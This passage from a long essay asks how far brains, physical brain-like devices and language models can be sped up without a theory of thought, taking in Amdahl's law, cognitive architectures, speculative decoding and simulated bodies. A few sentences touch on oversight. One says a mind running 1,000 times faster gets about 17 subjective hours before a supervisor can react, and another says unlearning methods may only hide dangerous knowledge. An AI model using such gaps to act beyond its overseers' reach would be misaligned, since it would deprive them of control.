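Myers still has one good point after this derivation, because the inputs have to speed up too. In the comments he accepted that programmers could set a simulation's time scale as they liked, but he said that this would spoil its inputs from the outside world, and that a brain without any inputs would soon go insane. Unless somebody also planned to build "a vastly sped up model of the whole universe", he wrote, the fast brain would be stuck in a sensory deprivation tank.

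Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, replied that the brain model can run in a virtual environment sped up by the same factor. The model couldn't converse normally with people outside, but could still exchange text, recordings and videos with them. Hallquist, whose blog post had set off the argument, thought that Myers had missed the sections of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap about simulating a body and its surroundings.

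The mathematics supports them. If x includes the state of the brain, the virtual body and the virtual world, most of what used to be input becomes part of the system. The derivation then applies to the whole system, and no outside source has to keep up. The virtual world doesn't have to be a whole universe, either. Andrew G. thought that classical mechanics would be enough to keep a simulated person sane, unless that person had a physics laboratory. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* predicts that such a world would need far less computation than the mind itself, which is plausible because a person notices so little of the world at any one time.

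So this part of the objection applies to a fast mind that depends on slow surroundings, such as real eyes and ears or other people. Those surroundings cause difficulties, but they don't stop a fast copy from working in a world that keeps pace with it.

### Parts that have speeds of their own

Builders might instead make a physical device, with an electronic part in place of each neuron, synapse and axon. Such a device has no simulated clock to keep the parts in step. Each part's natural speed depends on what it is made of, so Myers's worry about different parts becomes a real engineering problem.

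In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined a device of this kind, and his figures illustrate the problem. Synapses respond to signals in thousandths of a second, while the experimental electronic switches of the time responded more than 100 million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He estimated that the device would think roughly a million times faster than a brain, based on the smaller of these two speedups, because the switches would have to wait for signals to arrive.

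He then considered shortening the signal paths. With thin wires and small switches, he expected a structure like the brain to fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so each path in the device would be around 11 times shorter. That fits his revised estimate of more than ten million times the speed of a brain, although he thought cooling might force such machines to run more slowly.

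These estimates of how fast the device could run don't show that its parts would stay in step. If engineers replaced each part of a brain with its fastest electronic equivalent, the switches would speed up by a factor of 100 million, but the signals by only one million (or ten million with the shorter paths). To keep the parts in step, engineers would have to run the switches below their top speed.

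The two pulses show that the wires wouldn't all speed up equally either. Suppose the axon with the 8-millisecond delay is 8 millimetres long and carries signals at 1 metre per second, while the axon with the 5-millisecond delay is 10 centimetres long and carries them at 20 metres per second. Both speeds are realistic, since axons vary greatly in thickness and insulation. Engineers then replace each axon with a wire of the same length that carries signals at 100 million metres per second.

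A signal now crosses the short wire in 0.08 nanoseconds and the long one in 1 nanosecond. The short path used to be slower than the long one but is now faster, because it has sped up by a factor of 100 million and the long path by only 5 million. For a uniform speed-up of one million, the delays should be 8 and 5 nanoseconds. The engineers therefore have to slow the wires by different amounts, adding 7.92 nanoseconds to the short one and 4 nanoseconds to the long one.

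To shorten every axon's delay by the same factor, the emulation's builders need to know each original delay. Electron microscope images show an axon's length, thickness and insulating sheath, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, and recordings from living tissue could improve it. The builders don't need to know what the pulses are used for, such as helping an owl find a mouse or a person follow a tune.

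Learning is harder to speed up than signalling because in a brain it involves physical growth. In Drexler's device, tiny computers and molecular machinery at the synapses would handle that growth, and the computers would exchange messages in place of the brain's chemical signals. But the machinery's speed is limited too. Elsewhere in the book, Drexler expected a molecular construction machine to place about a million atoms per second. In a device that runs a million times faster than a brain, changes that take a real synapse an hour must finish in 3.6 milliseconds, enough time for one such machine to place only 3,600 atoms. That might be enough to adjust a very small switch, but it wouldn't grow much of a new wire.

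Engineers could get round this by giving each synapse many more machines, or by laying spare wires in advance and connecting them when needed. They could also store the strength of each connection as a number in electronic memory, which would make part of the device more like software. Otherwise, the device would think a million times faster than a person but learn too slowly to keep up with its thinking. Designers of existing chips with physical model neurons, some of which run much faster than real ones, face smaller versions of the same problem.

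A physical copy could also go wrong because of interactions that don't appear in any wiring diagram. One of Myers's readers remarked that brains seem to use many effects that computer engineers work hard to eliminate. Electronic circuits can use such effects too. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit, on a reconfigurable chip, that could tell a high tone from a low one. It had no clock, and a few of its cells affected the result even though no chain of connections linked them to the output. Anyone who built a faster version from the wiring diagram alone would have left those cells out. Similarly, builders of a fast physical brain would have to find any such effects between neighbouring neurons and speed them up along with everything else.

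### The timing that builders need

In software, a uniform speed-up takes no extra knowledge of the brain. A copy that is accurate at normal speed stays accurate at any speed, as long as its environment speeds up by the same factor. In hardware, builders have to set the timing of every process themselves, including the slow ones, which are easy to forget. For example, the stronger of a rat's two memory traces for a new taste lasts about three hours. In a physical copy of a rat that ran 1,000 times faster, it would have to last about 11 seconds.

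The copy must preserve the speed of each process relative to the others. If the builders measured every process as 10% slower than it really is, the copy would be the same mind running slightly slower than they intended. If they made that mistake with only one process, such as the recovery of synapses after heavy use, the copy would behave differently from the original.

All of this is component knowledge. An engineer who gives one wire a delay of 8 nanoseconds and another a delay of 5 needs to know that the pulses used to take 8 and 5 milliseconds, but not why it is useful for them to arrive together. Somebody with a theory of hearing might guess which delays mattered most and save a lot of measuring. Byrnes and Koene would no doubt add that without such theories the builders would probably miss some of the processes. But a missing process would be a fault in the copy at normal speed too.

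Running the copy faster would even help reveal faults of this kind. If an error in some slow process gave the copy seizures after a month of simulated life, builders who ran it at 1,000 times normal speed would see them in about 43 minutes.

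## Speeding up some parts more than others

Builders may be unable or unwilling to speed up every part of a mind equally. In a physical device like Drexler's, the electronic neurons could speed up more than the machinery that changes their synapses. Or somebody might want to give a copied person instant recall and leave everything else unchanged. A uniform speed-up preserves a brain's behaviour whatever the brain is doing, but the effect of an unequal one depends on how the parts rely on one another.

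### The slow tenth

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out how much a computer gains when engineers improve only one part of it. Suppose a task takes an hour, and a fraction p of that time goes on work that engineers then make s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the task now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours. The speed-up of the whole task, S, is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

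If 90% of a mind's work runs 1,000 times faster, the whole mind runs only about 9.9 times faster. In a task that used to take an hour, the sped-up work shrinks from 54 minutes to about three seconds, but the rest still takes six minutes. Even if the sped-up work took no time at all, the mind would run only 10 times faster.

| Share of the work that runs 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
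|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

One of Myers's readers made a similar point about brains, arguing that the slow step is the delay at each synapse, not travel along the axon. If a signal takes one millisecond to cross the synapse and one to travel along the axon, making the axon instantaneous would only double the signal's overall speed.

Amdahl's law assumes the task stays the same. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger tasks. If the mind with the slow tenth still worked for the original hour, it could do about 900 times as much work, provided all the extra work was of the fast kind. It might check 1,000 memories before each decision instead of one. That would make it more thorough, but it would no longer be the same mind doing the same thinking in less time.

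Builders can find the slow part without knowing why it is slow. A programming tool called a profiler records how long a program spends in each part of its code. The owner of the mysterious factoring program could run one and find that a single block of instructions takes 90% of the time. The owner could move that block to a faster processor without understanding its method, but would have to know what the block computes to replace the method with a more efficient one.

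### One decision at a time

The effects of an unequal speed-up are easier to see in a mind that people designed. Soar is an architecture like ACT-R, but it is meant mainly for building AI agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how both follow the cycle of the Common Model, in which procedural memory selects one action about every 50 milliseconds while the other parts run at their own pace. Declarative memory can handle only one search at a time.

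*Score* (2023) divides Soar's cycle into five phases. Soar takes in new input, then applies all the rules that fit the situation, some of which propose next steps. It then chooses one step, changes its working memory accordingly, and sends any commands to the body. If it can't choose, it treats the choice as a new problem and works on that with the same cycle. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists selecting one action at a time among the principles that Soar and ACT-R share with a third architecture, Sigma.

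A programmer who blogs as scijones suspects that no mind can avoid such a bottleneck. In *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones imagines a swarm whose members act quickly on different information. To count as a single mind, they would eventually have to agree on what had happened, and reaching agreement might bring the bottleneck back. This is speculation, as scijones admits. A mind with a bottleneck can still run faster if the bottleneck speeds up too.

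Suppose somebody asks an ACT-R model where its keys are. Deciding to search memory takes 50 milliseconds, retrieving the answer takes, say, 300, and deciding to speak takes another 50. If only retrieval becomes 1,000 times faster, the total falls from 400 milliseconds to 100.3, which is only about four times faster. If only the decisions become 1,000 times faster, the total falls to 300.1 milliseconds, which is about 1.3 times faster.

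The model may also behave differently. The original search left time for six more decisions, and working memory showed that declarative memory was "busy". A rule might have used that time to glance at the kitchen table. With instant recall, the rule never fires, so the model always answers from memory, even if somebody has moved the keys. Laird mentions that an agent can also monitor how quickly its memories arrive. If it treated quick recall as a sign of reliability, it would now trust all its memories.

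A builder could make a worse mistake by speeding up the whole memory module. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that the time ACT-R takes to retrieve a memory depends on its activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the model has used it. If we leave out context and noise, ACT-R's usual equations for the retrieval time, T, and the activation, A, are

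T = F · e^(−A)

A = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use of the memory, and F sets the general pace of retrieval. To make retrieval 1,000 times faster, the builder only has to divide F by 1,000. But if the memory module's clock also runs 1,000 times faster, every t becomes 1,000 times longer, because the model still uses its memories at the old rate. Each activation then falls by about 3.45, which slows retrieval by a factor of about 32, so the net speedup is only about 32 times instead of 1,000. ACT-R also can't retrieve a memory whose activation is too low, so the model loses access to many memories it could retrieve before.

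ACT-R has separate settings for retrieval and forgetting, so anyone who can read its equations can avoid this problem. In a copied brain, the same synapses and chemicals may affect both, and nobody will have labelled them. To speed up recall alone, builders would need to understand the brain's organisation well enough to know which processes perform recall and which ones recall must stay in step with.

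Both architectures can also learn to skip steps, which makes them faster without shortening the cycle. ACT-R merges pairs of rules that often fire in sequence and cuts out the memory search between them. After enough practice, the model might answer the question about the keys in a single 50-millisecond step. Soar does something similar with whole chains of reasoning. The designers didn't need to know which skills the model would practise, but they had to understand the architecture well enough to build a mechanism that merges steps safely.

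### Counting on another part to be slow

A profiler shows where a program spends its time, but not whether some other part relies on a delay. The Unix system that Marcus Ranum helped move to faster hardware had this problem, which programmers call a race condition. The result depends on which of two events happens first, and nothing enforces the order.

If the system waits a fixed number of clock ticks for a disk drive, a faster clock reaches that number before the drive is ready. Ranum said the system might then miss a signal and fail to wake another device, such as the network controller. Someone who looked only at the broken device could take a long time to suspect the clock.

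The usual fix is to make the system wait until the drive signals that it is ready, which works with a drive of any speed. Programmers need to know that the drive must be ready before the system continues, but not what the files on it are for. ACT-R and Soar already work this way when they search their memories, because a rule that needs the result of a search can't fire until the result arrives.

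Herbert Simon described another case in which parts can safely run at different speeds. In 1962 he called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the general state of the others.

Simon's example was a building with well-insulated outer walls, ordinary walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If some places start out warmer than others, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. You need only each room's average temperature to predict how one room warms another.

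Suppose the temperatures of the cubicles in each room used to even out in five minutes, and thinner partitions cut this to five seconds. The rooms would still take hours to even out with each other, and their temperatures would follow almost exactly the same course as before. But if thicker partitions made the cubicles take a day, the average temperature of a room would no longer be enough to predict its effect on the next one. So speeding up a fast part is safe if it already settles long before its neighbours respond to it.

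Speeding up a part that already finishes long before its neighbours need the result hardly speeds up the mind as a whole, because that part isn't the bottleneck. To make a mind much faster, builders have to speed up the processes that its other parts wait for or respond to, and those are the ones whose timing may matter.

Some parts of the brain never settle into a steady state. In a nursing rat, the oxytocin neurons fire in a burst about every five minutes. If those neurons alone ran 1,000 times faster, the bursts would come about three times a second, and the mammary glands would receive an almost continuous supply of oxytocin instead of separate pulses.

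The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that brains have many dependencies of this kind. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes human intelligence as a system of specialised, interdependent parts, tuned to run on neurons that fire up to about 200 times a second. In 2009 he added that evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with the others as they are, so an apparent improvement to one part may make the rest work less well. His example was an enlarged frontal cortex, but the argument applies equally to a faster one. It doesn't apply to a uniform speed-up, which leaves the parts' relative speeds unchanged.

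Real brains tolerate some uneven changes. In 2008 Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled a region called HVC in the brains of zebra finches, which slowed activity there while other regions stayed warm. The birds sang up to 45% more slowly, but their notes sounded almost the same. Cooling another region in the song pathway had no visible effect on the song's timing.

This experiment shows that when one part of a circuit changes pace, the rest can sometimes follow, and that researchers can use experiments to find the part that sets the pace. But Long and Fee knew where to put their cooling device because earlier research had shown which regions control song. A 45% slowdown is also a very mild test compared with a 1,000-fold speed-up.

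### Faster language models

Language models are the best evidence that engineers don't need a theory of how a system thinks to speed it up. Nobody copied them from a brain, and researchers don't understand well how they reach their answers. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares them to steam engines, which people built long before they understood the physics. People disagree about whether a language model has a mind, but it does a lot of work that used to require one.

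A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far through its whole network, so it can't choose the next token until it has chosen the previous one. When a model serves a single user, the chip usually spends most of its time fetching the model's weights (the numbers adjusted by training) from memory, and much less doing arithmetic with them. Engineers can discover this by measuring, and the main ways to speed up a model follow from it.

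The simplest way to speed up an emulation is to run it on a faster chip with faster memory. The chip carries out the same operations on the same numbers in less time, as it would for the factoring program.

Another way to speed up a model is to store its weights less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip has to fetch only a quarter as much data. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so engineers test it before and after, and they may keep some weights more precise if the scores drop. They learn how much detail the model needs without learning what the detail does. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a similar approach for brains, in which researchers would simplify a detailed brain model until its behaviour noticeably changes.

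In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. This works because the draft supplies the text the large model needs to calculate its own probabilities at every position at once. Checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip fetches the weights only once.

The check can leave the large model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the text so far is "On the kitchen", and the small model would continue with "table" 60% of the time and "counter" 40% of the time, while the large model would choose each word 50% of the time. The program always accepts "counter", but accepts "table" only five times in six, and writes "counter" whenever it rejects "table". "Table" then appears 60% × 5/6 = 50% of the time, as it would if the large model had worked alone.

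If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts n tokens at a time, each pass of the large model produces on average

(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens, including one that the large model supplies itself. With a = 0.8 and n = 5, that is about 3.7 tokens per pass instead of one. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time too.

Yuhui Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version of the method, EAGLE-3, made models up to 6.5 times faster. In May 2025 Nvidia used EAGLE-3 with 8-bit arithmetic and other software changes to run Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, at more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. That was four times Nvidia's previous best on the same generation of chips. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a mode that runs its Claude Opus 4.6 model up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price.

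People speak at two or three words a second, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens a second produces words about 300 times faster. None of these methods required understanding how the model decides that "table" is a good word. Engineers did need to know how the network passes numbers from one layer to the next, that it produces a probability for each possible token, and that it can process many positions at once. They knew this because people had designed the network, even though its abilities came from training.

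### What researchers can read in the models

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, are still a long way from a full explanation, and some leading teams no longer make one their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

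One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Skipping the written steps can also save time, since each token requires a pass through the network, so a model can become faster and harder to understand at the same time.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studied individual neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main job, often with small related ones, and that researchers cannot yet explain 2–4%. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of another model's neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions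 to his essay, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable and that the essay does not show that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Even if he is right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how billions of weights together produce a proof or a plan. Such a list could still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons can help to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour, and that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. Someone who wants to trust a fast model has good reason to seek this kind of understanding, but engineers made the models fast without it.

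### Waiting for the tests to finish

A language model that works as an agent writes, searches files, runs programs and waits for the results. Suppose a coding agent spends six minutes of a ten-minute task writing and the other four waiting for tests to run. If the model becomes ten times faster, the task takes 4.6 minutes. If it becomes 1,000 times faster, the task still takes slightly more than four minutes, so the agent as a whole is only about 2.5 times faster.

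Engineers can often speed up the tools as well. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. At the same time, the company cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. Few users would have noticed that delay with a slower model. Engineers could find and reduce it without knowing anything about how the model writes code. Slow experiments and human replies are harder to shorten.

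Fast agents can run into race conditions too. An agent might start a web server and test it before it is ready, then waste time looking for a fault in code that works. As with the disk drive, the agent can avoid this by waiting for a ready signal from the server.

### From language models to brains

Language models show that engineers can make a thinking system faster without a theory of thought. They are much weaker evidence about copying brains, because their engineers know every component exactly from the start. Every weight is in a file, every operation has an exact definition, and anyone with the file can run the original and the faster version and compare them. Builders of a brain emulation would first have to reach that position, and language models don't resolve the objections that Byrnes and Koene raise about getting there.

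Language models and brains also differ in how their parts interact. Each layer of a language model starts only after the layer before it has finished, so engineers can make one layer twice as fast and another 50 times as fast without changing the network's answer. A neuron in a living brain responds without waiting for all its inputs, and the absence of a late signal may itself affect what happens next.

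A software emulation can avoid this problem because it keeps track of simulated time. Suppose a profiler shows that 90% of the computing time is spent on synapses. The builders can move those calculations to special chips, and as long as the program waits for all the results before each new step, every signal still arrives at the right simulated time. All the brain's processes then speed up by the same factor, even though only some of the calculations were made faster, so the builders need no more understanding than before. They would need more if they made the synapses themselves faster in simulated time, or built a physical device whose parts don't wait for one another.

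Some of the methods that work for language models would be hard to use on an emulation. In speculative decoding, the small model often predicts correctly because it only has to pick the next token from a fixed list, often of around 100,000. A small brain model would have to predict the state of billions of neurons and trillions of synapses. It would almost never be exactly right, and in a chaotic system even a small error could spread. Builders might accept an approximate prediction, but they would have to know which errors matter to how the brain works.

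## A fast mind in a body and a world that run at normal speed

A fast copy in software keeps its timing only if its surroundings speed up with it. The real world doesn't speed up, which is why Myers thought a very fast brain would be stuck as if in a sensory deprivation tank. At k = 1,000, if a friend takes one second to answer a question, the fast mind waits almost 17 minutes of its own time. It also can't listen to the answer in the ordinary way, because a voice that vibrates 150 times a second reaches it as a change in air pressure that repeats about every seven seconds.

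*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal (k = 10,000) whose friend drops a teacup. He says the fall would seem to last several hours, long enough to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A fall from table height would actually seem to last a little over an hour, which is still long enough to read the papers.

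Isolation could harm a fast mind very quickly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people who lack sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days, and at k = 1,000 an emulation would live through three days in about four minutes. Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But he thought that even crude fingers, with crude eyes or ears, might make its life worth living and let it write novels or do mathematics. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book suggests that a fast mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being virtual or very tiny.

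### A body and a world in software

A virtual mind needs a simulated body and simulated surroundings that run at its speed. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the software into three parts. The brain emulator sends signals to the muscles. A body simulator turns these into movements, and an environment simulator calculates the effects, such as a cup sliding across a table. Signals then return to the brain through simulated eyes, ears and skin. If all three parts share one simulated clock, the cup seems to the mind to slide at an ordinary speed.

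The body also supplies the brain with nutrients, hormones, dissolved gases and perhaps immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that human metabolism involves roughly 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules. Their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so a computer can update them far less often than it updates neurons. Simulating this chemistry gets harder if the model has to include interactions between proteins, because there may be about 650,000 such interactions in humans.

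The surroundings can be adequate, with enough sights and sounds to keep the brain active and let builders test it, or convincing enough to pass for reality. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the video game technology of 2008 might already be adequate. A convincing world needs a lot more, including touch that updates about 1,000 times a second, but it doesn't have to be perfect, because people accept a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it.

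Their estimates for a mind running at normal speed show how the costs compare:

| What the computer simulates | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| About 600 muscles and the tissue around them | 10¹⁴ |
| Sound in a room two metres across | Up to 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| A convincing world for all the senses | Several times 10¹⁴ |
| A brain of simple pulsing neurons (level 4) | 10¹⁸ |
| A brain with compartments and chemical concentrations (level 6) | 10²⁵ |

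Even if the body and the world together took 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need only a thousandth as many as the simpler brain model. Running everything 1,000 times faster multiplies all these figures by 1,000, so the proportions stay the same.

The spinal cord contains only about 13.5 million neurons, but they can learn, and they may store some of a person's control over standing and walking. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that builders who scan only the brain could attach a generic spinal cord and let the two adapt to each other. This might take months of the mind's own time, during which the simulated body would be practically paralysed. At k = 1,000, three months of the mind's time would take a little over two hours of outside time.

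Whether a generic body is good enough is a harder question. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that the body's hormones and metabolism constantly affect the brain and a person's experience, so a faithful copy may need an accurate reconstruction of the original body. The second is that the brain matters most for identity, and any body that provides a working feedback loop will do if the emulated brain can adapt to it. People remain recognisably themselves after paralysis and organ transplants, which favours the second position, but these patients all still have human body chemistry.

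### Bodies a few millimetres tall

Hanson pointed out that virtual reality can be anything its users like when they are relaxing, but for work it has to reflect the physical or social world they are working on. A fast mind that handles physical objects, for example to repair a machine, therefore needs a physical body that can keep up with it. Hanson's solution is to make the body smaller.

Suppose engineers build a body s times shorter than a person's, with artificial muscles that pull equally hard for their cross-section. Each muscle's force falls by a factor of s², but the weight of each limb falls by s³, so the limb accelerates s times faster. It also has s times less distance to travel. The time to cover a distance d at acceleration a is

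t = √(2d/a)

so dividing d by s and multiplying a by s makes each movement s times quicker. This assumes that the artificial muscles can contract that fast.

Hanson's 1994 example is a person about 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 of human height, whose mind runs about 260 times faster than a human's. He assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second at normal speed, and that it can run on the tiny mechanical computers Drexler proposed. The hardware would then fit inside the head and use about 16 watts, which is a lot of heat for a body of about four cubic millimetres. Hanson imagined such people glowing in air or living underwater to keep cool, among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises every five and a half minutes. In his later work, he gives an em at k = 1,000 a body about a millimetre tall.

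Gravity doesn't fit this scheme, because a small body falls with the same acceleration as a large one. If s is 1,000, a fall from the body's own height is only about 32 times quicker, not 1,000. A full-sized person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds. A 1.8-millimetre person at k = 1,000 would experience a fall from their own height as lasting 19 seconds, even without air resistance. Hanson acknowledges that gravity would seem weaker to such people and winds stronger. Walking and pouring a drink would feel wrong, so the mind would have to relearn them.

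Sight and voice would change too. A smaller pupil blurs an image more, and a smaller throat makes higher-pitched sounds. Solving these problems doesn't require a theory of thought, but they make a tiny body a less faithful substitute for a human one than a virtual body could be.

Hanson also considers leaving the brain in one place and operating a body elsewhere. The distance then matters, because signals can't travel faster than light. He estimates that ems at k = 1,000 must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal takes at least a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to them. A signal to the other side of the world and back would seem to take more than two minutes.

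### Waiting for experiments

Bostrom's fast mind has time to order a replacement for a dropped teacup before it hits the floor. But if the shop delivers the next day, the wait will feel like 27 years to the mind.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar point about science in *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody, however clever, could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. They would need new experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to give results. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly added that although computer models run faster than the things they represent, people must still test the models against the real things, which run at normal speed.

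*Superintelligence 6* places this argument in the wider debate about how suddenly machine intelligence could transform the world. The argument is a version of Amdahl's law, in which the laboratory is the slow part that limits the overall speedup.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, proposes four ways to speed up experiments: make each one faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, and choose better ones. One robotic system it describes tests 1,536 chemicals at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Researchers could also shrink experiments, for example by dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Once experiments have confirmed a model of some process, a fast mind could run the model at its own speed and learn from it without returning to the laboratory each time.

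These methods help most when the experiments don't depend on one another. A thousand drug trials can run side by side, but if each has to follow its patients for five years, the results still take five years. A mind running at k = 1,000 would wait 5,000 years of its own time for them.

Choosing better experiments can save time even when they must be done one after another. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with a week of thinking and a week of growing cells. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes less than two hours in all, and the project takes about ten weeks instead of twenty. If extra thought also cuts the number of rounds from ten to three, the project takes about three weeks. That is nearly seven times faster than the original twenty weeks, with a factor of two from faster thinking and a factor of more than three from needing fewer experiments.

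*Think Twice* offers historical evidence that people often fail to use what they know. The ancient Greeks and Romans, for example, had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. *Think Twice* also estimates that innovation was three or four times faster during the Second World War than before it. This is a rough guess, and the wartime period also had far more money and many more researchers, so it is poor support for a speed-up of thousands of times.

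AlphaFold's success with protein shapes partly supports both sides. It can predict in minutes a structure that might take a laboratory months to measure, but only because researchers had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from. Kelly seems right that a fast mind can't skip an experiment unless existing data can replace it, though the reply is also right that nobody knows how few experiments it would still need.

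Construction has the same problem as biology. Hanson notes that even transport across a city would seem very slow to ems running at 1,000 times human speed, since a half-hour delivery would take three weeks of their time. He also expected that the first uploads would work mostly with ordinary people and with machines designed for human speeds, so paying for much faster hardware might not be worthwhile.

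Sandberg (2018) warns that faster computation opens a gap between the speed of a machine and the speed at which people can control it. If a supervisor needs a minute to read a warning and press a button, a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human one (k = 1,000) has almost 17 subjective hours to continue what it was doing.

### The signals a body sends

Builders of a virtual body have to know which signals a real body normally sends the brain, and when. The science fiction writer Nick Wolven, who describes himself as a layman, thinks this will be very hard in *To WBE or Not To WBE*. His main example is hunger, which depends on blood sugar, body temperature and the state of the gut, and affects people's moods and plans as well as their eating.

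Wolven compares the brain to a thermostat that turns the heating on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and off above 76. A simulation of the thermostat needs a stream of temperatures as well as these rules. If its makers let the temperature change by eight degrees every simulated hour, and run each hour in a thousandth of a second, the heating switches on and off too fast for anyone to see. They can tell something is odd because they already know how a thermostat should behave, but builders who fed random bodily signals to an emulated brain wouldn't know what result to look for.

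A body model can be based on doctors' measurements of how blood sugar and hormones change over a day, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing it against signals recorded from living people's nerves and spinal cords. The model has to respond to what the emulated person does, so that skipping lunch makes them hungry, and a played-back recording can't do that. Building such a model takes knowledge of how the gut, the blood and the glands affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of nutrients and hormones could give a realistic response to eating.

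The body's signals must also arrive on the brain's schedule. The body releases cortisol, a stress hormone, in pulses roughly an hour apart, so at k = 1,000 the pulses must come about every four seconds. A full day and night must fit into 86 seconds. A virtual body does this automatically if it shares the brain's simulated clock. But if the mind's eyes were connected to a real window, a 12-hour night would seem to last more than a year. Marcus Ranum, who raised the example of the Unix system, worried that an emulation that received no heartbeat signal might conclude that its heart had stopped.

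A fast mind would send commands faster than a full-sized robot body could follow them. A person's brain might control a reach for a cup with half a second of signals to the arm. At a speed-up of k = 1,000, those signals would end after half a millisecond, before the arm had started to move. An interface would have to stretch them back to half a second, and the mind would experience a wait of more than eight minutes before its hand reached the cup. To build the interface, engineers need to know which signals control which muscles and how the muscles normally respond.

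All this is knowledge of what parts of the body and brain do, which is more than component knowledge but much less than a theory of thought. Builders must know that blood sugar falls after a missed meal and that the brain responds, but they don't need to know how hunger makes somebody cut a meeting short, because the copied brain reproduces that process.

### Slow conversations and long lives

A fast mind can talk to ordinary people by slowing down. If its body and surroundings are simulated, the program can advance them and the brain together at k = 1, so that a friend's voice sounds normal. The program can also pause the mind while the friend thinks, so that the answer seems to the mind to come at once. Neither method requires new knowledge of the brain. A mind with a physical body has to be more careful, since pausing halfway through a step could make the body fall over.

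If a fast mind spends one hour a day talking at normal speed and the other 23 hours running at k = 1,000, it lives through about 2.6 years between one day's conversation and the next. Its friend will want to continue yesterday's argument, which the fast mind may barely remember.

A fast mind could keep company with other fast minds. Hanson expects emulations to settle at a few common speeds, which would let those at the same speed talk normally. Builders would need some idea of how much company and variety a person requires. They can't learn this by measuring synapses, but they can use the long record of how prisoners, sailors and hermits cope with isolation, even without a theory of why company matters.

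No such record covers lives much longer than a century. A mind that ran continuously at k = 1,000 would live 300 years in less than four months. Hanson suspected that after a few hundred or a few thousand years, uploads might go mad in some unknown way, or gradually lose the ability to learn. The same could happen to a mind at normal speed if it lasted that long, but a fast one would reach that age before its builders had much time to study it. With a theory of how minds age, they might foresee the problem. Without one, they could let a single copy run ahead of the others to see what happened, which would be cruel if it went wrong. They could also restart the mind regularly from an early backup, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

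## The computing cost of copying without understanding

For an emulated mind to live 300 years in four months, a computer must run it 900 times faster than real time. The computing power required depends on how much detail the builders have copied. Builders who don't know which details matter have to include them all, while those who know what a circuit does may be able to replace it with something that needs much less computing.

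### What an edge detector costs

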